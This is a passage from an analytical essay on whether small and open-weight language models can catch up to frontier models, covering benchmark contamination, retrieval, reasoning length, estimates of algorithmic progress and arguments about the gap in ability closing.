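Some of the small models' apparent progress may come from tuning to particular tests. Epoch AI considers such tuning more likely with small open models, but closed models have the problem too. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that gains on this popular coding test increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training.

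*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two practices. In "benchmaxxing", a developer trains on material that resembles a test. In "benchleaking", the test's own questions or answers get into the training data. The researchers looked for benchmaxxing by using 89 coding tasks and versions of them with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Part of the drop could be because the altered tasks are harder.

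The evidence of leaked tests is much stronger. The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and let them keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, including the official solutions and a typing error. When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, the Baidu model's average over 20 tests fell from 85 to 69, and it dropped from first place to last. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model that one developer fitted onto a 128 GB laptop, lost only 1.5 points.

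All of these models have more than 27 billion parameters. The results show that open-weight developers differ greatly in how clean their scores are, but not that small models have less clean scores than large ones.

### Looking facts up

Advocates of small models reply that a model doesn't need to store facts it can look up. Lookup works best for the facts that small models lack. Much of Bojie Li's test comes from Wikidata, a public database, so a model with access to it could find many of the answers. The text of English Wikipedia, about 4.5 billion words or roughly 27 GB, fits on a cheap disk and takes up no graphics card memory until the model retrieves an article.

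Search can bring models of this size close to the leading models at research tasks. Xie et al. (2026), in *QUEST*, trained a 35B model to search the web and write reports, and it matched or slightly beat closed systems on several tests. In *Archi* (2026), a team at CMS, a large particle-physics experiment at CERN, built an assistant that searches for information to answer questions about running the experiment. With the best Qwen set-up, the assistant did as well as with GPT-5.3, released about four months earlier, but not as well as with GPT-5.5.

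A very small model may not make good use of what it finds. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) used a scale from 0 to 1 to score conclusions drawn from medical research for factual accuracy and completeness. Search tools raised Qwen3.5-9B's score only from 0.228 to 0.248. The much larger GLM-5.2 gained 0.171, though under looser rules. Besides finding papers, a model has to judge which results matter and how they fit together.

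Looking things up also takes time and memory. At the speed assumed earlier, a gaming card running the 27B model needs about 16 seconds to read a search result of 30,000 tokens. The intermediate results take about 8 GB, judging by measurements for an older 32B model, and that is over half of the memory an RTX 5090 has left after loading the 17 GB file. Each further search adds to both the time and the memory, and *Archi* found that repeated searches gave better answers but longer waits. Searching the web also tells a search company what the user is working on, which defeats part of the purpose of running a model at home.

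### Thinking for longer

A small model can also make up for its size by writing out more reasoning before it answers. On the newer, harder version of the index, Qwen3.8-27B scores 10 with reasoning switched off and 20 at the highest reasoning setting, where it writes 3.4 times as many tokens. It already scores 16 at the lowest reasoning setting, and going from 16 to 20 takes two thirds more tokens.

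That extra reasoning multiplies the arithmetic by about as much as switching to Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter model would, but the 27B model still fits on one card. Someone with a home machine can therefore make up for limited memory by letting the model think longer.

Long reasoning can take a lot of time. At the highest setting, the model writes about 110,000 tokens per index task, which would take an RTX 5090 at least 17 minutes. If all those tokens had to stay in memory, they would need about 31 GB at the rate measured for the older 32B model, twice what the card has free. Programs can discard earlier reasoning between steps, and newer models may need less memory per token, but long reasoning still takes time and memory on a small card.

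More reasoning helps with some tasks much more than others. Across 30 pairs of models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, it added only 2.3 points on average, about as much as making a model 1.4 times larger. In the November test on model parameters, it raised Qwen3.8-27B from 4.1 to 7.5, still far below the leaders. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that Qwen3 32B with reasoning completed fewer tasks than GPT-5 and took more than twice as long per completed task, at 90 seconds.

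Agents can also use extra time to take more steps. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on a long computer-security task. A model that ran out of turns scored zero, even if it had completed parts of the work. With a looser limit, open-weight models scored highest, and one matched the strongest closed models at less than a tenth of the cost. This is good evidence that long tasks don't always need a closed model, but weaker evidence about models small enough for a gaming card, because many of the best open-weight models are far larger.

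### Work that needs neither

Many jobs don't require rare facts or long reasoning. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's test, models with 3 or 4 billion parameters were reliable at following instructions and using a single tool. At 4 bits per parameter, a model that size takes about 2 GB and runs on almost any recent laptop. On the full set of tasks, Gemma 4 26B on a desktop Mac cost 0.2 cents per completed task and took 16 seconds, compared with 3.3 cents and 41 seconds for GPT-5.

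These results support Nvidia researchers' argument that small models can take over most of an agent's routine steps. But even the best small models completed only 84% of the tasks that needed two tools in sequence, so someone has to decide which steps to give them and check the results. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend sending routine steps to small models and difficult planning to a frontier model. That greatly reduces the cost, but the user still needs an account with a large developer for the hardest work.

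## Do gains in training efficiency reach small budgets?

The lag estimates above assume that a better training method cuts everyone's compute by the same factor. So do people who hope to train models at home when they extrapolate from the falling cost of training GPT-2. But some methods cut compute by a much larger factor on large training runs than on small ones. If most progress comes from such methods, people with small budgets will wait longer than the estimates imply.

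### How fast training is getting cheaper

Researchers measure gains in training efficiency by how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. They usually call these gains algorithmic progress, although most of the figures also include gains from better training data.

The most widely used figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They took test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which the effective numbers of parameters and tokens grow every year:

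$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

$Y$ is the year of publication, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ are growth rates. On this fit, the pretraining compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall of almost threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period. The exponents depend on the date but not on the size of the training run, so the formula assumes that new methods help small and large runs equally. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the effect of scale changed over time. These predicted the results nearly as well, so the data could not show whether that assumption is right.

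Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores in place of loss. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and assumed that a model's capability $C$ depends on its training compute $F$ and on the quality of its methods and data, $b$:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

To find $k$, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. With $k = 0.168$ and $b$ rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$ a year. This estimate depends heavily on which Meta models are used to find $k$. Using Llama 2 gives a factor of 4, using Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. They note that progress might be faster at $10^{25}$ operations than at $10^{21}$, but they had too little data to check.

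Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls after a model first reaches it, which is closer to a small developer's problem. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI. For each score level on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher drew a line through the models that had each reached it with less compute than any before. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and almost 60-fold a year on a weighted average.

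The result doesn't depend on a few inefficient models being used as starting points. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 used enormous amounts of compute, possibly to make up for weaker methods, which would have let the next developer match them with much less. Without those models, the average drops to 44, but the median stays at 16. An estimate from a single pair of models can still be absurd. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with around a fifth of the compute, which works out at $5^{12}$, or 240 million-fold, a year.

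The catch-up rate also includes ability that small models get from larger ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small mixture-of-experts model, came out seven and a half months after the company's 72B model and beat it with about a tenth of the compute. Larger models had helped to teach it, though, and that figure leaves out the compute used for them.

Anson Ho, the lead author of both papers above, reviews all these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho's best guess is a tenfold efficiency gain each year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. This estimate includes training after pretraining, which the 2024 paper left out. Ho also concedes that the 2024 paper has a serious problem because it treated all laboratories as equally skilled at any given time. According to a critique by Parker Whitfill, correcting for this could make the estimated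 growth rate up to nine times slower.

Policy documents use different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3- to 60-fold. *The Closing Window* also warns that governments could no longer control AI through compute if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Where the 22,000-fold gain came from

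Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the 2024 figure. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer, which turns gradients into changes to the parameters, and the method for tracking word order. For most components, the model with the older version needed less than twice as much compute.

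All the changes they tested were worth 7.9-fold together. Multiplying the separate results would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for three things they did not test add a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens:

$$7.9 \times 2 \times 3 \times 1.6 \approx 76$$

That is almost 300 times less than 22,000. To explain the rest, Gundlach and colleagues looked for methods that save more compute as runs get larger.

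The best candidate is the Transformer, the design behind all the large language models discussed so far. Before 2017 the leading design was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer relates each token directly to the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss no model can avoid, and fitted a curve to each design:

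$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, and $\alpha$ came out at 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If both designs are to reach the same loss, the LSTM needs $G$ times as much compute as the Transformer, where

$$G(C) \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx C^{0.39}.$$

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes a bigger run. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute budget multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

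The second such method is the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and text. Ignoring the rule reduced efficiency only slightly on small runs, but at 2023 budgets following it improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7, assuming developers had been using the older advice it replaced.

For a run of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training efficiency has risen 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a run of $10^{16}$ operations, the total gain is only about 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware over a similar period. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones.

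Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an example of how the usual method of measuring algorithmic progress misleads people in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose everyone switched to Transformers in 2018 and then invented nothing more, but kept building bigger models. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at 2025's scale than at 2018's, the method would show a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though no algorithms had improved since the switch.

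Whether efficiency appears to improve can depend on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a hypothetical series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The Transformer comparison is the useful one for someone training a model today, because they already have the Transformer and cannot gain from switching to it again.

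I find the direction of the effect much easier to believe than its size, partly because the experiments were tiny. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, the LSTMs had at most 20.5 million, and the final runs took three days on eight old data-centre cards. The estimate for 2023 extends the LSTM's curve across about five more orders of magnitude of compute. Even if the curves are right at $10^{16}$ operations, a 25% error in the difference between the two exponents could put the 3,360-fold total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data and left out post-training.

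### How small is a small budget?

A gaming card at the speed assumed earlier finishes $10^{16}$ operations in under two minutes. That is too short to train a useful language model, so the 20-fold figure has little bearing on serious work at home. In a year the same card performs $3.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, a quarter of the typical 2023 run. Interpolating between the gains at $10^{16}$ operations and at the typical 2023 run gives a year-long run on this card a gain of roughly 2,000-fold since 2012, or about twofold a year. A hobbyist willing to train for a year has therefore received most of the historical benefit.

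Patel and Han tested this directly for shorter runs in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. The largest runs took $10^{19}$ operations, a little over a day on a gaming card. They scored the models on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the six years, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

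That is about half the usual threefold rate. Patel and Han suggest their runs were too small to benefit from some of the methods, several of which mainly keep very large runs from breaking down. They also left out synthetic data, and multiple-choice questions are a poor measure of coding or long reasoning. Their figure is still the best available for someone who trains from scratch with public methods.

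Better data may be the part of progress that favours small budgets. Careful filtering helps a small model a lot because its capacity is limited, while mediocre text does a large model little harm. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites work in which the benefit of filtering shrinks with compute until it is better not to filter. Mixture of experts, by contrast, seems to help more at large budgets. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant efficiency gain of a factor of 2, but Forethought cites estimates of 7 and 20 at larger budgets, both growing with compute.

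The slow rates also reflect researchers' goals. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that progress so far has favoured large runs, but that a field short of compute might develop methods that make better use of small ones. The NanoGPT speedrun offers some evidence for this. Its entrants optimised only one small model on fixed hardware, and they achieved a 31-fold speedup in 22 months, or more than sixfold a year. Part of that came from faster software, and tricks tuned to one target may not work on another, but small runs clearly had plenty of room for improvement.

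### What each rate does to the lag

The lag formula requires the rate at the follower's budget, because the follower has to train the model. The table multiplies each estimate by the 1.4-fold yearly gain in hardware price-performance used earlier. The last column gives the time until a year of training on one gaming card could match a run of $10^{26}$ operations.

| Gain per year from methods and data | Source | Lag with a thousandth of the budget | Wait for one gaming card |
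|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | Patel and Han, small runs | 8.8 years | 13 years |
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 budgets | 6.4 years | 10 years |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 4.8 years | 7 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 3.2 years | 5 years |
| 10× | Anson Ho's best guess | 2.6 years | 4 years |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 2.2 years | 3 years |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 1.6 years | 2 years |

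A company with a thousandth of the leader's budget could train a model with about $10^{23}$ operations. The middle rows probably describe such a company best if it works alone, and the lower rows if it can also learn from other developers' models. The top two rows fit an individual who starts from scratch. Those two rows assume that gaming cards keep improving, which recent prices make doubtful. With no hardware progress, the 13 years in the first row would become 23.

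None of the rows accounts for an invention that favours large training runs. Suppose somebody publishes a design that improves on the Transformer in the same way that the Transformer improved on the LSTM. A developer with a thousand times as much compute as another would get an efficiency gain $1000^{0.39} \approx 15$ times as large. If the design were worth a 100-fold increase in compute to the larger developer, it would be worth about a sevenfold increase to the smaller one.

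The improvements that help most at scale are also harder for small developers to find. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that they need the most compute to discover and validate. On a small run, such a design may look no better than a well-tuned older one.

### Methods that stay secret

Followers can use only the methods they know about, and frontier companies now publish very little. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that a meaningful part of efficiency gains stays with the developer that made them, so methods may spread more slowly than people often assume.

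The same study attributes frontier progress mainly to compute, which is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated in recent years. It also finds that, below the frontier, the compute needed for modest abilities fell by as much as 8,000-fold. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding by Gundlach and colleagues because they compared designs on the same text, while released models also benefit from better data and each developer's own techniques.

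Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. He said frontier companies were regularly making discoveries, most of which improved efficiency around 1.2-fold and a few tenfold. Byrnes doubts the fourfold figure because it would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. He estimates that improvements to the core methods since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, total less than tenfold. He suspects double counting. For example, a company that buys more chips may see the share of their capacity it can use fall from 60% to 40%. If it then restores that share to 60%, it may record a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, though an outsider would see only that it has more chips. Alternatively, Amodei may know of methods that Byrnes does not.

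Rich developers don't seem to keep secrets from each other for long. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, the ten best models, from several companies, were within 0.2 points of each other. The top score was rising 0.55 points a year, so the tenth model was about four months behind the first. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, reportedly with less compute, and then published its method and the model. Chinese developers have become the main source of detailed training recipes, which small developers can read for free.

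Keeping methods secret for four months matters less than the size of the budget. If methods improve threefold a year, the secrecy adds only about three months to a lag of 4.8 years.

Secret data may be a more lasting advantage than secret methods. A commenter on Byrnes's essay noticed that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two open model families from 2023 on a common-sense test using about a tenth of their compute. DeepMind's published methods don't obviously explain this. Byrnes points to the training text, which included 2.1 terabytes of books, compared with about 0.1 terabytes for the open models. A competitor that rediscovered DeepMind's methods would still lack the four million scanned books.

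### A method nobody has found yet

Byrnes expects a different kind of AI, one that might replace language models. It would learn more like the brain does and would not get its abilities from human-written text. Once someone implemented it efficiently, he expects it would need very little compute to go from a random start to general intelligence. If he is right, neither better gaming cards nor smaller language models would decide who can train capable AI, because existing machines might already be enough.

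He uses the history of language models to argue that such a change could be sudden. In his reading, people found the Transformer, corrected one mistake about how to scale it, and have since made only modest improvements to the core method. Most of the remaining progress came from data, larger budgets and adapting software to new chips. This suggests that once people know what they are building, they soon get close to the most efficient way to build it. A new kind of AI would then improve quickly too, especially if each experiment were cheap.

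Critics dispute Byrnes's account of the history. One commenter listed more than a dozen published techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including Muon, which may double efficiency by itself. A co-author replied that their paper covered only innovations up to 2023. Byrnes then raised his estimate for the core methods from a three- to fivefold gain to about tenfold. Image recognition also fits his account poorly, since the compute needed to match a leading 2012 model fell 44-fold over the next seven years.

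A larger problem is that the history supports the claim about speed but offers no evidence that a brain-like method would need little compute. The biggest known improvement, the Transformer, helps most on large training runs. The brain shows that a learner can become generally intelligent without reading trillions of words, but nobody knows how much compute imitating it would take. Small unconventional models such as the Tiny Recursive Model have beaten much larger ones cheaply, though only on narrow puzzles. Byrnes himself calls the analogy with language models fairly weak evidence.

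If somebody did find such a method, large developers could adopt it too and run it on far more hardware. But they would no longer be the only ones able to afford the experiments that their lead now largely rests on. With a method this cheap, a university group or a hobbyist could run the decisive experiment first.

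## Does the gap in ability close while the gap in spending grows?

A lag in years does not show how much worse the follower's model is. GPT-4 came out four years after GPT-2 and was much better, but four years might matter little once progress has slowed. Thompson, Hans Gundlach and Jayson Lynch argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that progress will slow. They call a model "meek" if it is trained or run on a small budget, and they expect meek models to come close to the best ones even while the richest companies spend more every year.

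### A thousand dollars against a growing budget

The argument starts from diminishing returns. If a developer divides training compute $C$ well between parameters and text, the pretraining loss is roughly

$$L = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

As in the Chinchilla formula, the constant is the loss that no model can avoid. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining avoidable loss, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

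Now suppose two developers each start with $1,000, enough for $10^{20}$ operations. Better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective every year, and better hardware buys 1.4 times as many operations per dollar. Both developers benefit, so the one with a fixed budget gains $2.8 \times 1.4 = 3.92$-fold a year. The leader also raises its budget 3.57-fold a year and gains 14-fold. Thompson's team took that figure from the fivefold yearly growth of training compute between 2010 and 2022, divided by 1.4 for cheaper hardware. After $t$ years the difference in loss is

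$$\text{gap} = 0.85\left(3.92^{-0.155t} - 14^{-0.155t}\right)$$

where 0.85 is the avoidable loss both developers start with.

| Year | Leader's budget | Loss with $1,000 | Leader's loss | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

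The gap in loss is widest after 3.3 years and then shrinks, although the leader's budget keeps growing. If the leader stopped raising its budget in year 5, at $580,000, the gap in year 10 would be 0.06. Continuing to raise the budget to $340 million, 580 times as much, lowers the leader's loss by only another 0.02.

As found earlier, a developer with a fixed budget falls further behind the leader in time. In year 10 the small developer reaches the loss that the leader had in year 5.2, and in year 20 it reaches the loss that the leader had in year 10.4. The gap in loss still closes, because by then the leader is improving so slowly that ten years of progress lower its loss by only 0.01.

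The date of the peak doesn't depend on the starting budget:

$$t_{\text{peak}} = \frac{1}{0.155 \ln 3.57}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln 14}{\ln 3.92}\right) \approx 3.3 \text{ years}$$

The timing of the peak depends on the exponent. With 0.057, which OpenAI's researchers estimated in 2020, before the Chinchilla results, the peak comes after about nine years. The last row of the table is a mathematical exercise, since $110 trillion is about the world's annual economic output.

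The formula also overstates what the small budget can buy. Thompson's team dates the start to 2017, so year 10 is 2027, when $1,000 should buy a lower loss than Chinchilla's, which the same formula puts at 1.92. In 2024, Meta used about $3.9 million worth of computing for a model that scores about as well as Chinchilla. At the 4.2-fold yearly fall in cost used earlier, matching that model in 2027 would still cost about $80,000. Part of the error arises because DeepMind measured the curve with 2022 methods, so starting it in 2017 counts five years of better algorithms twice for both developers. Correcting this makes every gap 2.2 times as large but doesn't change the timing.

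The assumption that both developers gain equally from better methods is also generous. If the small developer's methods improve only 1.57-fold a year, the rate Patel and Han measured on small runs, the gap peaks at 0.36 and is still 0.24 in year 10.

### Catching up by running a model

People who only want to run a model catch up much faster. Thompson's team considers a user who can pay one cent per million tokens and asks how large a model that buys. Epoch AI had found that the price of a given level of ability falls at least ninefold a year, and the team treats this as ninefold growth in the effective size of the model the user can afford. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model ten times larger comes from a training run with a hundred times the compute, so the growth in size counts squared. Better training methods add the usual factor of 2.8:

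$$9^2 \times 2.8 \approx 227$$

The effective training compute of the user's model thus grows 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leader's. If the best model starts with a thousand times as much, the user can run the best model available after two and a half years, and the gap stays closed from then on because no better model exists.

The team concedes that this counts some algorithmic progress twice. The ninefold rate also comes from companies that sell access. Someone who keeps the same machine gains only from better models, and Gundlach's study of prices put that gain at threefold a year. At that rate, the calculation gives 25-fold growth, and making up the same distance takes almost 12 years. Actual results have been better than this slow case, since models that run on a single gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier in 2025.

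### What has happened to the gap so far

The paper's evidence is mixed. Thompson's team compared the best MMLU-Pro score among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best score at any price. The gap was widest in 2023 and 2024 and then closed quickly, as the calculation for running models predicts. The team had no figures for training costs, so it used parameter counts to compare training budgets. By that measure the gap stayed constant or grew, and the team calls the result inconclusive. Developers now overtrain small models so heavily that size is a poor guide to what a model cost to train.

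A much larger set of comparisons supports convergence. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses LM Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4, so a few companies releasing more models does not fully explain the crowding at the top.

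But the developers trailing the leader were also raising their budgets, so their progress doesn't show what a fixed budget can do. Comparisons between open and closed models have the same weakness, and they show no clear narrowing. Epoch AI reports that the four-month gap on its general index had widened slightly since October 2025. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate that the gap in computer security is four to seven months.

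A steady lag in time can mean a large gap in ability while a skill is improving fast. The best score on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open models about seven months behind. At that average pace, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 36 points. Once closed models approach 100%, the same lag will make almost no difference to scores.

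The evidence that fits the argument least well comes from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's own measurements of pretraining loss, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits trend lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026. Under the convergence formula, the leader's yearly improvement should have shrunk to a fifth of its size between 2022 and 2026, but OpenAI's became seven times as large.

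These figures come from 13 models made by one company and tested on its own code, so they can't be compared with those in the table. They also don't refute diminishing returns, because a burst of better methods can make loss fall quickly for a while on a curve that still flattens out. It matters to small developers whether they get those methods too. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. If the leaders' methods now improve faster than the published ones, the 2.8 in the table no longer applies to both developers.

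### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

A year later the same research group concluded that the answer depends on what one measures. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, take any measure $P$ that never falls as compute rises and ask what happens in the long run to

$$P(14^t C_0) - P(3.92^t C_0).$$

If $P$ has an upper limit, the difference goes to zero, because both developers approach that limit and the leader just gets there sooner. Test scores, for example, can't exceed 100%.

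If $P$ has no upper limit, the difference vanishes only when $P$ grows more slowly than $\log \log C$ (the proof assumes that $P$ grows smoothly enough). Each developer's compute grows exponentially, so its logarithm grows linearly, and in the long run the leader's logarithm is $\ln 14 / \ln 3.92 \approx 1.93$ times the other's. A second logarithm turns this constant ratio into a constant difference, so the difference does not vanish if $P$ grows as fast as $\log \log C$.

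| How the measure grows | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|
| Up to a ceiling | shrinks to zero |
| As $\log \log C$ | settles at 0.66 |
| As $\log C$ | grows by 1.27 every year |
| As a power of $C$ | grows exponentially |

Growth as slow as $\log \log C$ is rare. A millionfold increase in compute, from $10^{20}$ to $10^{26}$ operations, raises $\log \log C$ by only 7%. So in practice the gap closes if a measure of ability has a ceiling and persists if it has none. Fogelson and colleagues call these two kinds of measure "meek" and "mighty", and show that the classification stays the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially.

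They illustrate this with two software engineers who use coding agents. One has to check her agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. She measures it by its success rate, which can't exceed 100%, so after some years she will hardly notice whether she has the best model. Her colleague wants to hand over longer and longer jobs, and because the length of a job has no upper limit, he will always notice whether he has the best model.

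Both measures can come from the same data. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Fogelson and colleagues assume that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months and that a fixed budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed, with both starting from GPT-4 in March 2023. Their published code gives these values:

| Start of | Leader's horizon | Fixed budget's horizon | Leader's success at one-hour tasks | Fixed budget's success |
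|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9 hours | 1.2 hours | 87% | 53% |
| 2030 | 320 hours | 8 hours | 99% | 86% |
| 2035 | 121,000 hours | 217 hours | 100% | 99% |

By 2035, the engineer with one-hour tasks loses almost nothing by using the cheaper model. For her colleague, the cheaper model can do five weeks of work, compared with sixty years for the more expensive one. Fogelson and colleagues present these curves as an illustration rather than a forecast, and their seven-month doubling time is out of date. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months, which would close the gap in accuracy sooner and widen the gap in task length faster.

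Even accuracy has an unlimited version. Suppose an answer takes $T$ tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability $e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the avoidable loss. Then

$$\text{error rate} = 1 - e^{-\ell T} \approx \ell T,$$

so errors fall in proportion to avoidable loss, and halving them takes about 90 times the compute. In the $1,000 example, the small developer's avoidable loss is 1.9 times the leader's when the gap peaks, 7 times in year 10 and 52 times in year 20. Someone who asks a few questions a day will soon be unable to tell the models apart. A company that runs a model a million times a day and pays for every mistake will see the cheaper model fall steadily further behind.

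Chess programs went through something similar. A phone can now beat the world champion, so for anyone who wants to beat people, the gap closed long ago. But if one program beats a grandmaster in 99% of games and another in 99.9%, with no draws, then under the usual rating formula the stronger program would win 91% of games between them.

### What loss leaves out

Thompson's team says models converge because they all approach the same fixed target, human text. Predicting human text takes a limited number of abilities, and larger models learn increasingly rare ones. Reinforcement learning removes that target because a model that learns by attempting proofs or programs can become better than any person whose writing it has read. The team says it is uncertain whether its conclusions hold for models trained this way.

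This is a serious problem for the argument, because reinforcement learning has become a large part of training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* finds that the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rises with the budget, from about 20% to 28% in small models. If that holds for larger models, the richest developers should put the largest share into the stage that the loss formula doesn't cover. The best score on Epoch AI's index also began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. But Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on that kind of work.

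Tasks still have ceilings under reinforcement learning, though. A model trained to solve school mathematics, for example, can't score above 100%. Reinforcement learning mainly makes new and harder tasks possible, and the leader starts far from any ceiling on those.

Small differences in loss may also matter more than they appear to. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's models reach a log-perplexity (another name for loss) of 0.68 to 0.7. That window is 0.02 wide, and at the recent pace OpenAI would cross it in about seven weeks. If Pachocki is right, a gap of 0.09 could separate models with very different abilities. However, comparing companies by loss is hard because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. *Perplexity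 Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) also proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

Thompson's team also judges the gap by how much human text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better, given the probability each model assigned to every token. For 95% confidence, the number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap, which gives 13 tokens at the peak, 30 in year 10 and 220 in year 20. The team cites this rise as a sign that the models are becoming indistinguishable, but 220 tokens is only one longish paragraph. A human reader would need far more text and might never notice the difference.

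### When only the lead counts, and when decades are too long

A shrinking gap doesn't help the runner-up when only relative performance counts, as in the earlier trading and legal examples or when a government contract goes to the highest-scoring model. Fogelson and colleagues exclude such cases from their theorem because the reward depends on the rival's model as well as one's own. They acknowledge that a leader with more compute could win every time on a measure even as the gap on that measure approaches zero.

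Even where there is a ceiling, the gap closes slowly, which weakens the argument. In the $1,000 example, the gap takes about six years after its peak to fall by half, and another three or so for each halving after that. A decade is long enough for the winner-takes-all effects described earlier to set in. In *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, Murray reports that Lynch calls scale "a short-term strategy" for businesses and says the question is what they can build on the advantage before it fades. Some of what they build could last longer than the advantage.

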